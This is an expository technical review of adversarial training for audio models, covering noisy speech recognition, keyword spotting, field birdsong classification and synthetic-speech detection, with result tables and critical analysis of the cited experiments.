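The objective of Mądry and colleagues does not require a ball. Replacing the added signal by a transformation T_θ with parameters θ from an allowed range Θ gives

min over W of E[ max over θ in Θ of L(W, T_θ(x), y) ].

For speed changes, Θ might be all factors from 0.9 to 1.1. The search is then over one number, instead of the 16,000 in a search over added signals, and each candidate is a recording that could really occur.

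Gradient methods can miss the worst case even when they search only a few parameters. When Engstrom and colleagues followed the gradient with respect to angle and shift for 200 steps, the standard CIFAR10 network still appeared to be 62.7 per cent accurate. Ten random tries lowered its accuracy to 20.1 per cent, and a full grid search lowered it to 2.8 per cent. The gradient search got stuck because the loss had many low peaks and flat stretches. An audio test that relies on gradients alone could overstate robustness to speed or pitch in the same way, so a grid search is safer when there are only one or two parameters.

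Searching a full grid is too slow for training. The bottom row of the table comes from a faster method that draws ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This made training about six times slower, but it added 10 percentage points of worst-case accuracy over random augmentation on CIFAR10 and 20 on ImageNet, where random augmentation had brought almost no improvement.

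Engstrom and colleagues raised worst-case accuracy further, to 82 per cent on CIFAR10 and 56 per cent on ImageNet, by also classifying several randomly transformed copies of each test image and taking the most common answer. *SoundVote* applies the same idea to sound, taking a vote among the original clip and copies shifted up and down in pitch. The vote was right on 70.5 per cent of clips with shifts of two semitones, compared with 67.5 per cent with shifts of one semitone.

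Random search works poorly for filters, because ten random draws of 128 band gains will rarely come near the worst combination. On the log-mel spectrogram, however, a filter simply adds a gain to each band, so PGD can adjust the 128 gains directly and clip each to an allowed number of decibels. Work on microphone colouration uses a similar search for the worst filter, while work on synthetic speech keeps the norm-bounded perturbation and confines it to selected frequencies. Either way, the developer must decide in advance which changes to allow, and a network trained on the worst speed between 0.9 and 1.1, for example, has no guarantee at 1.25.

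## Speech recognition in noise and through a second microphone

Noise and microphone colouration make parts of the spectrogram louder or quieter but don't move the pattern of speech in time or pitch. A norm ball around the network's input features is therefore more likely to cover them than to cover most other everyday changes. *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018) supports this with an early experiment in which adversarial training made a speech recogniser more accurate in noise and through a second microphone. The model was small and of a kind that has since become less common, and later tests on larger models had more mixed results.

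### Recognition as the labelling of frames

Sun and colleagues used a hybrid recogniser, which combines two models. A neural network, called the acoustic model, gives class probabilities for each short frame of speech, and a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, handles pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2021, *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*).

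The classes are much smaller than words. Pizarro and colleagues used 95 of them to recognise spoken digits. Sun's group used 2,025 for newspaper sentences, each representing roughly one part of a speech sound in a particular context, such as the start of the "v" in "seven". Their network took 11 consecutive frames as input, with 40 mel bands each, or 440 numbers in total. At the usual spacing of 10 milliseconds, a one-second "seven" contains about 100 frames, and the network labels each one using that frame and the five on either side.

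Training requires the correct class for every frame, which an older recogniser supplies by aligning the known transcript with the recording. The acoustic model is then an ordinary classifier with a fixed-size input and one correct class per input, so adversarial training applies to it without modification.

### The training loop

Sun and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, the one-step version of PGD, which here moves each of the 440 input numbers up or down by exactly ε. For every small batch of frames, the training algorithm does the following:

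1. Update the weights on the original frames.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and from its signs the perturbation δ.
3. Add δ to the frames and keep their labels.
4. Update the weights again on the altered frames.

The perturbations depend on the current weights, so they change as the network learns. The network also trains on the unaltered frames, unlike in standard adversarial training, and this probably limits the loss of accuracy on clean speech.

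### How far ε = 0.3 reaches

On Aurora-4, the first of their two test collections, Sun and colleagues chose ε = 0.3 because it gave the lowest error on development data. This value is in units of the mel features, not the waveform. They extracted the features with standard recipes from Kaldi, an open speech toolkit that normally takes the natural logarithm of the energy in each band, and on that scale 0.3 is a change of 1.3 dB. They don't say whether they then rescaled the features. If they scaled each band to a standard deviation of 1, 0.3 would be a change of 3 dB in a band whose level has a standard deviation of 10 dB.

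A ball of radius 1.3 dB contains the effect of any microphone that changes each band by at most that much. It also contains the effect of noise on every cell where the voice is at least 4.6 dB stronger than the noise. At moderate noise levels, these cells include most of the peaks that carry the speech, but not the gaps between speech sounds.

So even for noise and filters, the ball covers only the milder changes. Any benefit in heavy noise must come from features that remain useful outside the ball.

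### Results on simulated and real noise

Aurora-4 consists of sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*. Its noisy training set has 7,138 utterances, some clean and some with one of six noises at SNRs of 10 to 20 dB, recorded with two different microphones. The baseline recogniser had therefore already learned from both kinds of change. These are the word error rates in per cent, including those for the teacher-student variants described below:

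| Training | Clean | Noise | Second microphone | Noise and second microphone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.21 | 6.08 | 6.41 | 18.11 | 11.05 |
| Adversarial | 3.51 | 5.84 | 5.79 | 14.75 | 9.49 |
| Teacher-student | 2.86 | 5.49 | 5.25 | 15.80 | 9.70 |
| Teacher-student, adversarial | 3.08 | 5.42 | 4.89 | 13.09 | 8.50 |
| Teacher-student, random signs | 3.62 | 5.69 | 5.60 | 14.89 | 9.48 |

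Adversarial training lowered the average word error rate (WER) from 11.05 to 9.49 per cent, a relative reduction of 14.1 per cent. The two noisy test sets contain 1,980 utterances each and the other two only 330 each, so the average mostly reflects performance in noise. About 92 per cent of the improvement came from the set that combines noise with the second microphone, where WER fell from 18.11 to 14.75 per cent. On the set with noise alone, WER fell by only 0.24 points. On clean speech, WER rose slightly, from 3.21 to 3.51 per cent, though a difference of that size on 330 utterances could be chance.

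Aurora-4's noise is simulated, but the other collection, CHiME-4, includes speech recorded on a tablet on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and on streets. With ε = 0.1, WER fell from 30.55 to 28.82 per cent on the real recordings and from 26.57 to 25.16 per cent on the simulated ones. These are relative reductions of 5.7 and 5.3 per cent, so the benefit was not confined to simulated recordings. It was largest on the bus (43.95 to 41.00) and smallest on the street (18.68 to 18.23). The ε of 0.1 cannot be converted simply to decibels, because the CHiME-4 features had also gone through a linear transformation fitted to each speaker.

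CHiME-4's training data also contained real and simulated noise, so in both collections the gain came from adding adversarial training to ordinary training on noisy data. The experiments don't show how well adversarial training would work in place of noisy data.

### Gradient signs against random signs

The adversarial loop updates the weights twice per batch and adds a disturbance to half of the network's inputs, and either of these might help by itself. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing the sign of the gradient with a random sign, while keeping the number of updates and the size of every disturbance the same.

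They ran this control within teacher-student training, which needs a clean and a noisy version of each utterance. A teacher network learns from the clean recordings. The student network receives the noisy version and learns to match a blend of the correct class and the teacher's probabilities for the clean one. Without perturbation, the average WER was 9.70 per cent. Random signs lowered it to 9.48 and gradient signs to 8.50. Random signs made the results worse on three of the four test sets and helped only on the one that combined noise with the second microphone.

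The gap is large because random changes mostly cancel out. To a first approximation, each of the 440 changes in a gradient-sign perturbation raises the loss, and the total increase is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If those values are all equal, random signs typically have a net effect about 21 (√440) times smaller, and they are as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

This is good evidence that the direction of the perturbation mattered, at least at this size. However, Sun and colleagues tuned ε for the gradient version, and Kireev and colleagues found, for images, that the benefit of random noise depends heavily on its strength. A larger random perturbation might therefore have narrowed the gap.

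### Wake words and spoken commands

Like the acoustic model, a keyword spotter, the small network that detects a word such as "Alexa", assigns one label to a short stretch of sound. According to the survey *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), retraining on gradient-sign examples greatly reduced both false alarms and missed keywords in one such system. In another, adding a penalty to the loss worked better than retraining when the speaker was far away or the room was noisy. *Disentangled Training with Adversarial Examples For Robust Small-footprint Keyword Spotting* (2024) reports 40 per cent fewer missed keywords on internal data at the same rate of false alarms. That method also handles each source of training data separately, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial examples.

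*Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Audio Augmentation for Keyword Spotting* (Ye, Ciccarelli and Kulis, 2024), a paper from Amazon, compared several kinds of augmentation with SpecAugment, which hides random strips of the spectrogram during training. Neither random perturbations nor ordinary adversarial ones beat SpecAugment. An adversarial variant that changes the input to increase the model's uncertainty, instead of its loss, gave results close to SpecAugment's, and combining the two worked best.

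Ye and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. With 10,000 examples, their variant alone cut false alarms for the keyword "Echo" from 11.0 to 9.9 per cent. With 100,000, it cut them only from 5.5 to 5.4 per cent. The relative reduction also shrank for "Amazon" and "Computer", but for "Computer" it was still 28 per cent with the larger set. The recordings came from customers, not a controlled noise test, so the results are evidence about the value of more data and only indirectly about noise.

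Some studies use robustness to adversarial attacks as evidence of robustness to natural variation. *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025) treats variation between recordings of spoken Arabic letters as small perturbations of the waveform. It trains a classifier with PGD and compares it with an ordinary one under PGD attacks of increasing strength. Natural variation rarely makes only small changes to the waveform, so this comparison provides little evidence of how well the classifier would work in a noisy classroom.

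Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, found that ordinary noise augmentation made command recognisers more robust only in some configurations. Another option is to adapt the network after deployment, using the unlabelled recordings it receives. In *AdaKWS* (2025), strong white noise reduced a keyword spotter's accuracy to 41.3 per cent, and adaptation raised it to 69.9 per cent. A simpler method, which replaces the network's stored averages with those of the incoming sound, achieved most of that gain, reaching 67.4 per cent.

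### Models trained on far more speech

The approach carried over to early end-to-end recognisers, which use a single network to turn sound into text, with no separate labels for frames. Sun, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial regularization for attention based end-to-end robust speech recognition*, built adversarial examples into the training objective to improve robustness to noise. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) reports an improvement of about 10 per cent relative to its baseline in general recognition.

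In *Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller gain when they tried the 2018 method on SpeechLM, a recogniser pretrained on 960 hours of audiobooks. They fine-tuned it on 100 of those hours and tested it on eight other collections. The average WER was 36.24 per cent with the 2018 method and 36.47 without adversarial training. On CHiME-4, the WER was 46.10 per cent with the 2018 method and 35.65 with plain augmentation, which used noise, reverberation, pitch changes, filters and gaps.

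This wasn't an exact repeat of the 2018 method as Qi and colleagues describe it, because they have it working on the waveform, whereas Sun's group perturbed mel features. Small perturbations of mel features include the effects of mild filters. A result from synthetic-speech detection suggests that the difference could matter. In *Training Speech Deepfake Detectors Against Worst-Case Filters*, Alavi (2026) trained a detector on one-step adversarial noise in the waveform. On real-world recordings, it was more vulnerable to filters chosen to fool it than a detector without this training. The averages that Qi and colleagues report also need some caution, because their eight separate scores for the 2018 method average 35.0 per cent, not 36.24, and the discrepancy is larger than the gain in question. The wide gap on CHiME-4 doesn't depend on those averages.

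Qi's group proposed applying the perturbation at a later stage, after a fixed part of the network has converted the recording into a representation of its phonemes, the basic sounds of the language. The perturbation changes each coordinate of that representation by at most 0.01. The method searches for a perturbation that raises the recognition loss and has a similar effect on an augmented copy of the recording, which helps avoid perturbations that work only on one exact version of the sound.

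Perturbing the phoneme representation without the augmented copies gave an average WER of 35.18 per cent, worse than the 34.18 per cent from augmentation alone. With the copies, the average fell to 32.58 per cent and the CHiME-4 score to 32.68, and accuracy on audiobooks did not fall. The adversarial search evidently helped only when combined with realistic transformations. Raising the limit on the perturbation's size from 0.01 to 0.015 increased the average WER to 33.24 per cent.

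More recently, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested much larger models. They fine-tuned three public recognisers on Polish speech, with and without adversarial training, and then added background voices at an SNR of 15 dB. The adversarial training was designed to defend against attackers who know the public model. It perturbs the waveform using gradients from that model, sometimes mixed with gradients from the model being trained. It also keeps the trained model's internal representation of perturbed speech close to the public model's representation of clean speech, so the public model plays much the same role as the teacher in Sun's experiment.

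| Model | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, babble | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, babble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Medium | 9.6 | 12.9 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 12.2 | 22.6 | 16.8 | 20.7 |
| MMS-1B | 8.9 | 15.6 | 10.7 | 14.1 |

Part of the gain therefore remains in models trained on far more data, but the loss of accuracy on clean speech is larger. Babble added fewer errors to all three adversarially trained models than to the ordinary ones. Two of the three were more accurate in babble than the ordinary models, by 1.9 and 1.5 points, and Whisper was slightly less accurate. All three lost accuracy on clean speech, by 1.8 to 4.6 points. For a service that receives only clean speech and speech in babble, adversarial training would reduce total errors for MMS-1B only if more than about 55 per cent of the speech had babble behind it, and for wav2vec 2.0 only if more than about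 71 per cent did.

Nafez and colleagues compare these models only with ordinary fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on speech with added babble might have done as well or better. It would almost certainly have been faster, since their method took about twelve times as long per pass through the data as ordinary fine-tuning. In *Listen Like a Teacher*, Tripathi, Menon and colleagues (2025) trained Whisper on noisy speech, with a student model learning to match a teacher that was given the clean version. They also made some changes to the network's layers. Their method lowered WER in noise and preserved performance on clean speech.

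Large models may also gain less from such training because they already make fewer errors. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained several recognisers on 100 hours of speech, with and without added noise, reverberation and speed changes. The augmentation cut WER on noisy speech from 19.5 to 11.5 per cent for a model with few pretrained parts, but only from 5.4 to 5.1 per cent for one built on a pretrained wav2vec 2.0.

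## Birdsong recorded in the field

Sun and colleagues tested their speech recogniser on noises and microphones similar to those in its training data. Bird monitoring is a harder test for adversarial training because the field recordings differ from the training recordings in many ways at once. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* reports that small perturbations of the spectrogram during training improved recognition on the field recordings, by 10.5 per cent on average for the better of two networks. However, the training method has several parts, and the perturbations may not account for most of the improvement.

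### Aimed microphones and unattended recorders

Most training data for bird classifiers comes from Xeno-Canto, a website where volunteers upload recordings. Typically, someone points a directional microphone at one bird and labels the recording with its species. Ecologists who monitor a habitat instead leave an omnidirectional recorder in one place for long periods. The recorder picks up birds at all distances, often several at once, along with wind, traffic and other animals.

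*BirdSet* (Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of recording into a benchmark, with more than 6,800 hours from Xeno-Canto for training and about 400 hours from unattended recorders for testing. Experts labelled when each species calls in the test recordings. In the adversarial training experiments, the researchers trained a separate network for each of seven test sets, using Xeno-Canto recordings of the species found there. The test sets range from 21 species in the high Sierra Nevada to 132 in the Peruvian Amazon. Each network gives every species a score between 0 and 1 for each five-second segment.

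The main measure is class mean average precision (cmAP). For each species, it ranks all segments by score and averages the precision at every segment that contains the bird. If a bird sings in two segments and the network ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1 and 0.5, and the average precision is 0.75. The cmAP is the mean over species, so a species with a few calls counts as much as one with thousands.

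The first of the two networks, ConvNeXt, is a convolutional image classifier with about 88 million weights. The second, AudioProtoPNet, has the same body but a different final stage. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (*AudioProtoPNet*, 2024) designed this stage so that ornithologists could check the reasons for a decision. The body turns the spectrogram into an embedding, a grid of 8 by 19 positions with 1,024 numbers at each. The final stage stores 20 prototypes per species, each a list of 1,024 numbers that represents a typical piece of song. It finds the grid position most similar to each prototype and adds up these similarities, with learned weights, to get the species' score.

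### Perturbing the spectrogram and the weights

The training method, TRADES-AWP, differs from standard adversarial training in two ways. TRADES penalises disagreement between the outputs for the clean and the perturbed input, and AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) also disturbs the network's weights. For each batch, the procedure is:

1. Compute a perturbation δ of the spectrogram with one gradient-sign step of size ε.
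2. Add two losses. The first compares the output for the clean spectrogram with the correct labels. The second compares the output for the perturbed spectrogram with the output for the clean one.
3. Shift the weights slightly in the direction that raises this combined loss.
4. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights, undo the shift, and update the weights to lower the loss.

In symbols, the objective is

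min over W of max over v of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ],

where f is the network with weights W + v, and v is the weight perturbation. The researchers set λ to 1, which gives both losses equal weight. They limited v in each layer to 0.5 per cent of the size of that layer's weights and left it out for the first 8 of 20 passes through the data. L is an asymmetric loss, which gives little weight to species that are absent and that the network already scores low. Most species are absent from any given segment, so they would otherwise dominate training.

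Step 3 favours weights for which small changes barely affect the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation uses much the same idea to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs without adversarial inputs. Weight perturbation alone could therefore improve a bird classifier.

ε was 0.1, on spectrograms standardised by dividing by 13.162. BirdSet's spectrograms for these networks are in decibels, so 0.1 corresponds to about 1.3 dB. That is close to the estimate for Sun's recogniser on Aurora-4, so a ball of this radius also covers mild microphone colouration. It does not cover changes in distance, since a bird is 12 dB quieter at 40 metres than at 10 metres.

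### Attacks on the output and on the embedding

The researchers compared two ways of choosing δ. The output attack raises the classification loss, as in standard adversarial training. The embedding attack ignores the labels and tries to change the network's internal description of the sound. With z for the clean embedding and z′ for the perturbed one, it increases

D = average over the 152 grid positions of ( 1 − max(0, cos(z, z′)) ),

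where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of 1,024 numbers at a position. D is 0 if all the angles are zero and 1 if they are all at least 90 degrees.

D is at its minimum of zero at the clean spectrogram, so its gradient there is zero and gives a single step from that point no direction. The step probably gets its direction from the small random changes that the researchers make to the weights while computing δ. The embedding variant may therefore be closer to training with random perturbations than its name suggests.

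### Results at the seven sites

These are the cmAP scores on unperturbed field recordings, each averaged over five training runs. The sites are ordered by estimated shift, which measures how much the test recordings differ from the training recordings and is explained below.

| Test site | Estimated shift (thousands) | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, embedding | ConvNeXt, output | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, embedding | AudioProtoPNet, output |
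|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Peru | 10.9 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Coffee farms, Colombia and Costa Rica | 9.4 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| France and Spain | 8.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Sierra Nevada, California | 8.0 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Sapsucker Woods, New York | 7.9 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
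| Hawaii | 7.7 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada, California | 7.6 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Mean | – | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The headline gain of 10.5 per cent is for AudioProtoPNet, whose score rose from 0.38 to 0.42 with output attacks. ConvNeXt gained 7.9 per cent with the same attacks. With embedding attacks, ConvNeXt gained 2.6 per cent and AudioProtoPNet gained 7.9 per cent. This last figure is partly due to rounding, and the seven individual scores give a gain of about 6.4 per cent.

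The averages combine sites with very different results. With output attacks, both networks gained 0.06 or 0.07 in the Amazon and in Sapsucker Woods, and almost nothing in Hawaii or in France and Spain. Rauch and colleagues trained ConvNeXt five times on each of these sets in the ordinary way, and the scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between runs. Gains of 0.06 or 0.07 are well outside that variation, but a change of 0.01 could easily be chance.

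Results are less favourable for top-1 accuracy, the share of segments in which the highest-scoring species is really present. With output attacks, ConvNeXt's top-1 accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.59 in the Amazon but fell from 0.61 to 0.53 in the high Sierra Nevada, where cmAP had risen slightly. Averaged over the seven sites, it rose from 0.56 to 0.57, and AudioProtoPNet's rose from 0.54 to 0.57. Someone who only wants the most likely species for each segment would therefore gain less than the cmAP figures suggest, and would lose accuracy at some sites.

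### Little protection inside the ball

The researchers also attacked the trained networks with ten steps of PGD. They measured the damage with a robustness score,

exp( 1 − cmAP on clean input / cmAP under attack ),

which is 1 if the attack does no harm and approaches 0 as the cmAP under attack falls towards zero. Under embedding attacks with ε = 0.01, training with output attacks raised AudioProtoPNet's score from 0.74 to 0.89. In terms of cmAP, the network kept about 90 per cent of its clean performance instead of 77 per cent.

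Output attacks of the same size did much more harm. AudioProtoPNet scored 0.03 after ordinary training and 0.15 after training with output attacks, so it kept roughly 22 and 35 per cent of its clean cmAP respectively. At ε = 0.05, half the size used in training, every network scored below 0.01. The networks had therefore not become robust even to attacks smaller than those used in training, probably because training used a one-step attack and the test used ten steps. Reliable protection against every change of up to 1.3 dB thus does not explain their better performance in the field.

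The prototypes did become harder to manipulate. In another test, the attacker tried to make part of a recording's embedding resemble a randomly chosen prototype. A combined score for accuracy and resistance to this distortion rose from 0.27 to 0.65 at ε = 0.1. This matters to ornithologists who rely on the prototypes as explanations, but it is little evidence of robustness to wind or distance.

### Which part of the training helped

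The ordinary networks had already trained with many augmentations. The training program always shifted the recordings in time, added background noise from other field recordings to half of them and added coloured noise to a fifth. It often mixed up to three recordings to imitate several birds singing at once. It varied the volume, hid random strips of the spectrogram and occasionally replaced a recording with one that contained no birds. Adversarial training improved on networks trained this way, which is more impressive than improving on networks trained without augmentations. The augmentations did not include room responses or smooth filters like those of a different microphone, so the experiments don't show whether adding them would have worked as well as adversarial training.

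The comparison also changed several things at once, because adversarial training added the spectrogram perturbation, the disagreement loss and the weight perturbation. The researchers didn't test weight perturbation alone. They also didn't test random perturbations of equal size, a control that Sun's group had run for speech using random signs.

The search for the best ε gives some indirect evidence. The researchers tried five values on an eighth set of field recordings, from the Powdermill reserve in the north-eastern United States:

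| Network and attack | Ordinary training | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, embedding | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| ConvNeXt, output | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| AudioProtoPNet, embedding | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| AudioProtoPNet, output | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Training with ε = 0.001, a change of about 0.013 dB per cell, already produced most of the gain. Embedding attacks of that size did not measurably harm the ordinarily trained networks on these recordings, yet training with them raised cmAP by 0.07. Making the perturbation 200 times larger hardly changed the result. Such small perturbations seem unlikely to teach a network to cope with forest noise.

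Weight perturbation is more likely to have caused this part of the gain, since it was equally strong at every ε. The disagreement loss may also have contributed, because an asymmetric loss is generally above zero even when the two outputs are identical, so it can affect training without any perturbation of the input. Rauch and colleagues observed that large networks such as ConvNeXt overfit early to the Xeno-Canto recordings, so almost anything that limits overfitting might help in the field.

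The perturbation seems to account for a smaller part. Raising ε from 0.001 to 0.1 with output attacks added another 0.03 for both networks. With the rest of the training procedure unchanged, output attacks beat embedding attacks by an average of between 0.01 and 0.02 on the seven test sites.

### Which change the networks learned to handle

Even if the spectrogram perturbation caused all of the improvement, the experiments couldn't show which everyday change in sound it helped with. Field recordings differ from Xeno-Canto recordings in background noise, distance, microphone, the number of birds singing at once and how common each species is, and these differences vary from site to site.

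Rauch and colleagues single out the Amazon and Hawaii as difficult because both have overlapping calls and local background noise that is rare in the training data. Yet adversarial training brought one of its largest gains in the Amazon and none in Hawaii, so noise alone doesn't explain the pattern of gains.

The researchers also tested whether adversarial training helped more where the overall shift was larger. To estimate the shift, they passed training and test recordings through Perch v2, another bird classifier, and calculated the Fréchet distance between the two sets of embeddings for each species. This distance grows when the averages of the two sets lie further apart or when the embeddings spread out differently around them. The table of results gives the mean distance over species as the estimated shift.

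The rank correlation between this shift and the gain was 0.75 for embedding attacks and 0.43 for output attacks. With only seven sites, neither is significant at the 5 per cent level, which requires a correlation of about 0.79. Sapsucker Woods had one of the largest gains despite a fairly small shift. The shift also combines all the differences between the recordings into one number, so even a strong correlation would not show whether noise, recording distance or the microphone was responsible.

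More varied training data can bring a similar improvement. Heinrich and colleagues trained AudioProtoPNet without adversarial training on 9,734 species from around the world, instead of only those at each site, and its mean cmAP over the same seven sites was also 0.42. This network scored 0.31 in Hawaii and 0.54 in the high Sierra Nevada, compared with 0.25 and 0.50 for the adversarially trained networks, which were ahead by 0.01 or 0.02 at four of the other five sites. The training procedures also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that combining more species with adversarial training might work better than either alone.

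## Detecting synthetic speech: adversarial training compared with random augmentation

The birdsong experiments could not score noise, filtering or other everyday changes separately. Research on synthetic speech, or deepfake audio, offers a more direct comparison. In *I Can Hear You*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained one detector in four ways and tested each version on clean, distorted and adversarially perturbed recordings. Random augmentation accounted for most of the improvement on distorted recordings. Adding adversarial training on the waveform made the detector worse, while adding it only at high frequencies improved the detector slightly.

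### Data and detector

The training set contains about 690,000 real and 640,000 synthetic recordings. The real speech comes from six public collections, and half of it is clean and half noisy. Zhang and colleagues generated much of the synthetic speech with seven recent text-to-speech systems and processed some of it to sound noisy. Even the detector trained without random augmentation therefore learned from some noisy recordings.

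The real speech in the test set came from recent videos of celebrities and conversations. The synthetic speech came from seven sources absent from the training set, including commercial voice generators and social media, so even the clean test measures how well the detector works on unfamiliar generators.

The detector, RawNet3, takes the waveform as input. Its first layer is a bank of filters whose shapes it learns during training, followed by three larger blocks of layers. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy separately for real and synthetic speech, along with an F1 score.

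### Corruptions and random augmentation

Zhang and colleagues call everyday changes to sound "corruptions" and count 24 types, although their results chart names 25. Four are kinds of noise, and nine are filters, equalisers or the loss of high frequencies as sound travels through air. The rest include clipping, coarser rounding of samples, volume changes, simulated rooms, silenced passages and time-stretching. Some are nearly harmless, such as inverting the waveform. Pitch-shifting appears in their list of possible corruptions but not in the results, so the average result mostly reflects noise, filters and distortion.

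The augmentation scheme adapts RandAugment, a method from image recognition. For each training recording, it picks one or two transformations at random, applies each with a probability of 90 per cent and draws its strength from a preset range, without searching for the most harmful choice.

### Where the detector finds its evidence

Before designing their adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues tested which frequencies RawNet3 uses. They passed recordings through a high-pass filter, which removes everything below a cutoff, and gradually raised the cutoff. Accuracy began to fall sharply only when the cutoff reached 4 kHz for real speech and 6 kHz for synthetic speech. The detector could evidently recognise most synthetic voices from the top quarter of the spectrum alone.

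People can follow speech without the high frequencies, which contain mainly the hiss of consonants such as the "s" in "seven". These frequencies are also usually faint, so a small perturbation can change them a lot. Zhang and colleagues found that the lower frequencies alone do not carry enough information for a good detector, so they kept the high frequencies and tried to make the detector less sensitive to small changes in them.

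### Frequency-selective adversarial training

Their method, F-SAT, is a form of PGD that perturbs only part of the spectrum. For each recording, it does the following:

1. Compute the short-time Fourier transform and separate the magnitudes from the phases.
2. Add a perturbation δ to the magnitudes between 4 and 8 kHz.
3. Recombine the magnitudes with the original phases and invert the transform to get a waveform.
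4. Run the detector on this waveform, move each entry of δ by 0.002 in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the range from −0.005 to 0.005.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 once.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss on the original recording plus 0.1 times the loss on the perturbed one.

The perturbed spectrum is

X′ = (|X| + D·δ) · e^(jφ),

where |X| holds the magnitudes, φ the phases, and D is 1 between 4 and 8 kHz and 0 elsewhere. With 512-sample windows at 16 kHz, D selects the frequency bins from 128 to 256.

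Zhang and colleagues excluded phase perturbations from F-SAT because attacks on phase hardly changed the detector's predictions, and because training on perturbed high-frequency phases substantially lowered accuracy on clean speech. On their hardware, training took eight days with F-SAT, four and a half with waveform adversarial training, and two with neither.

### Results on clean and corrupted speech

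Both adversarially trained versions also used random augmentation. F1 treats synthetic speech as the class to be found.

| Training | Clean, real | Clean, synthetic | Clean, F1 | Corrupted, real | Corrupted, synthetic | Corrupted, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96.1% | 75.9% | 0.861 | 94.7% | 55.6% | 0.720 |
| Augmentation | 97.6% | 94.7% | 0.968 | 89.9% | 82.6% | 0.860 |
| Augmentation and waveform adversarial | 94.7% | 82.5% | 0.891 | 88.1% | 77.2% | 0.818 |
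| Augmentation and F-SAT | 97.5% | 96.4% | 0.974 | 94.8% | 83.0% | 0.885 |

Augmentation accounted for 0.140 of the 0.165 total rise in F1 under corruption. It cut the share of corrupted synthetic voices that the detector missed from 44.4 to 17.4 per cent, but the share of corrupted real recordings wrongly labelled synthetic rose from 5.3 to 10.1 per cent.

F-SAT brought those false alarms back down to 5.2 per cent, while the share of missed synthetic voices stayed almost the same. Only shifting the threshold would have lowered one error and raised the other, so F-SAT seems to have separated the two classes better. This evidence is limited to one reported score per model, with no range over repeated training runs. F-SAT shows little sign of helping to detect corrupted synthetic voices. In the paper's first version, *I Can Hear You* (2024), which reported somewhat different scores on synthetic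 speech, F-SAT detected 85.0 per cent of them and augmentation alone detected 85.6 per cent.

Aliasing did the most harm, and low-pass filters, time-stretching and noise also did more harm than the other corruptions. Zhang and colleagues produced aliasing by lowering the sampling rate and then raising it again, which removes the highest frequencies and adds distortion. Low-pass filters and many phone calls also remove these frequencies, and noise can mask them. F-SAT trains the detector on small changes between 4 and 8 kHz, but it can't restore information that has been removed or masked.

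Time-stretching leaves the sound in its original frequency bands, so it must harm the detector in another way. It may make real speech look synthetic. A phase vocoder rebuilds the waveform from an altered spectrum, and many speech generators also build their waveforms from spectra, so both may leave similar traces.

### Why the waveform training failed

On its own, the table suggests that norm-bounded adversarial training on the waveform harms robustness to everyday changes. But the same network also failed against the small waveform perturbations that such training is supposed to resist:

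| Training | Waveform attack, real | Waveform attack, synthetic | Waveform attack, F1 | Magnitude attack, real | Magnitude attack, synthetic | Magnitude attack, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.9% | 3.5% | 0.134 | 80.4% | 8.3% | 0.202 |
| Augmentation | 74.7% | 66.1% | 0.693 | 63.0% | 57.3% | 0.613 |
| Augmentation and waveform adversarial | 87.1% | 12.4% | 0.211 | 66.5% | 15.2% | 0.207 |
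| Augmentation and F-SAT, 0–8 kHz | 97.8% | 79.5% | 0.877 | 97.0% | 75.1% | 0.862 |
| Augmentation and F-SAT, 4–8 kHz | 90.2% | 88.0% | 0.910 | 93.3% | 91.5% | 0.924 |

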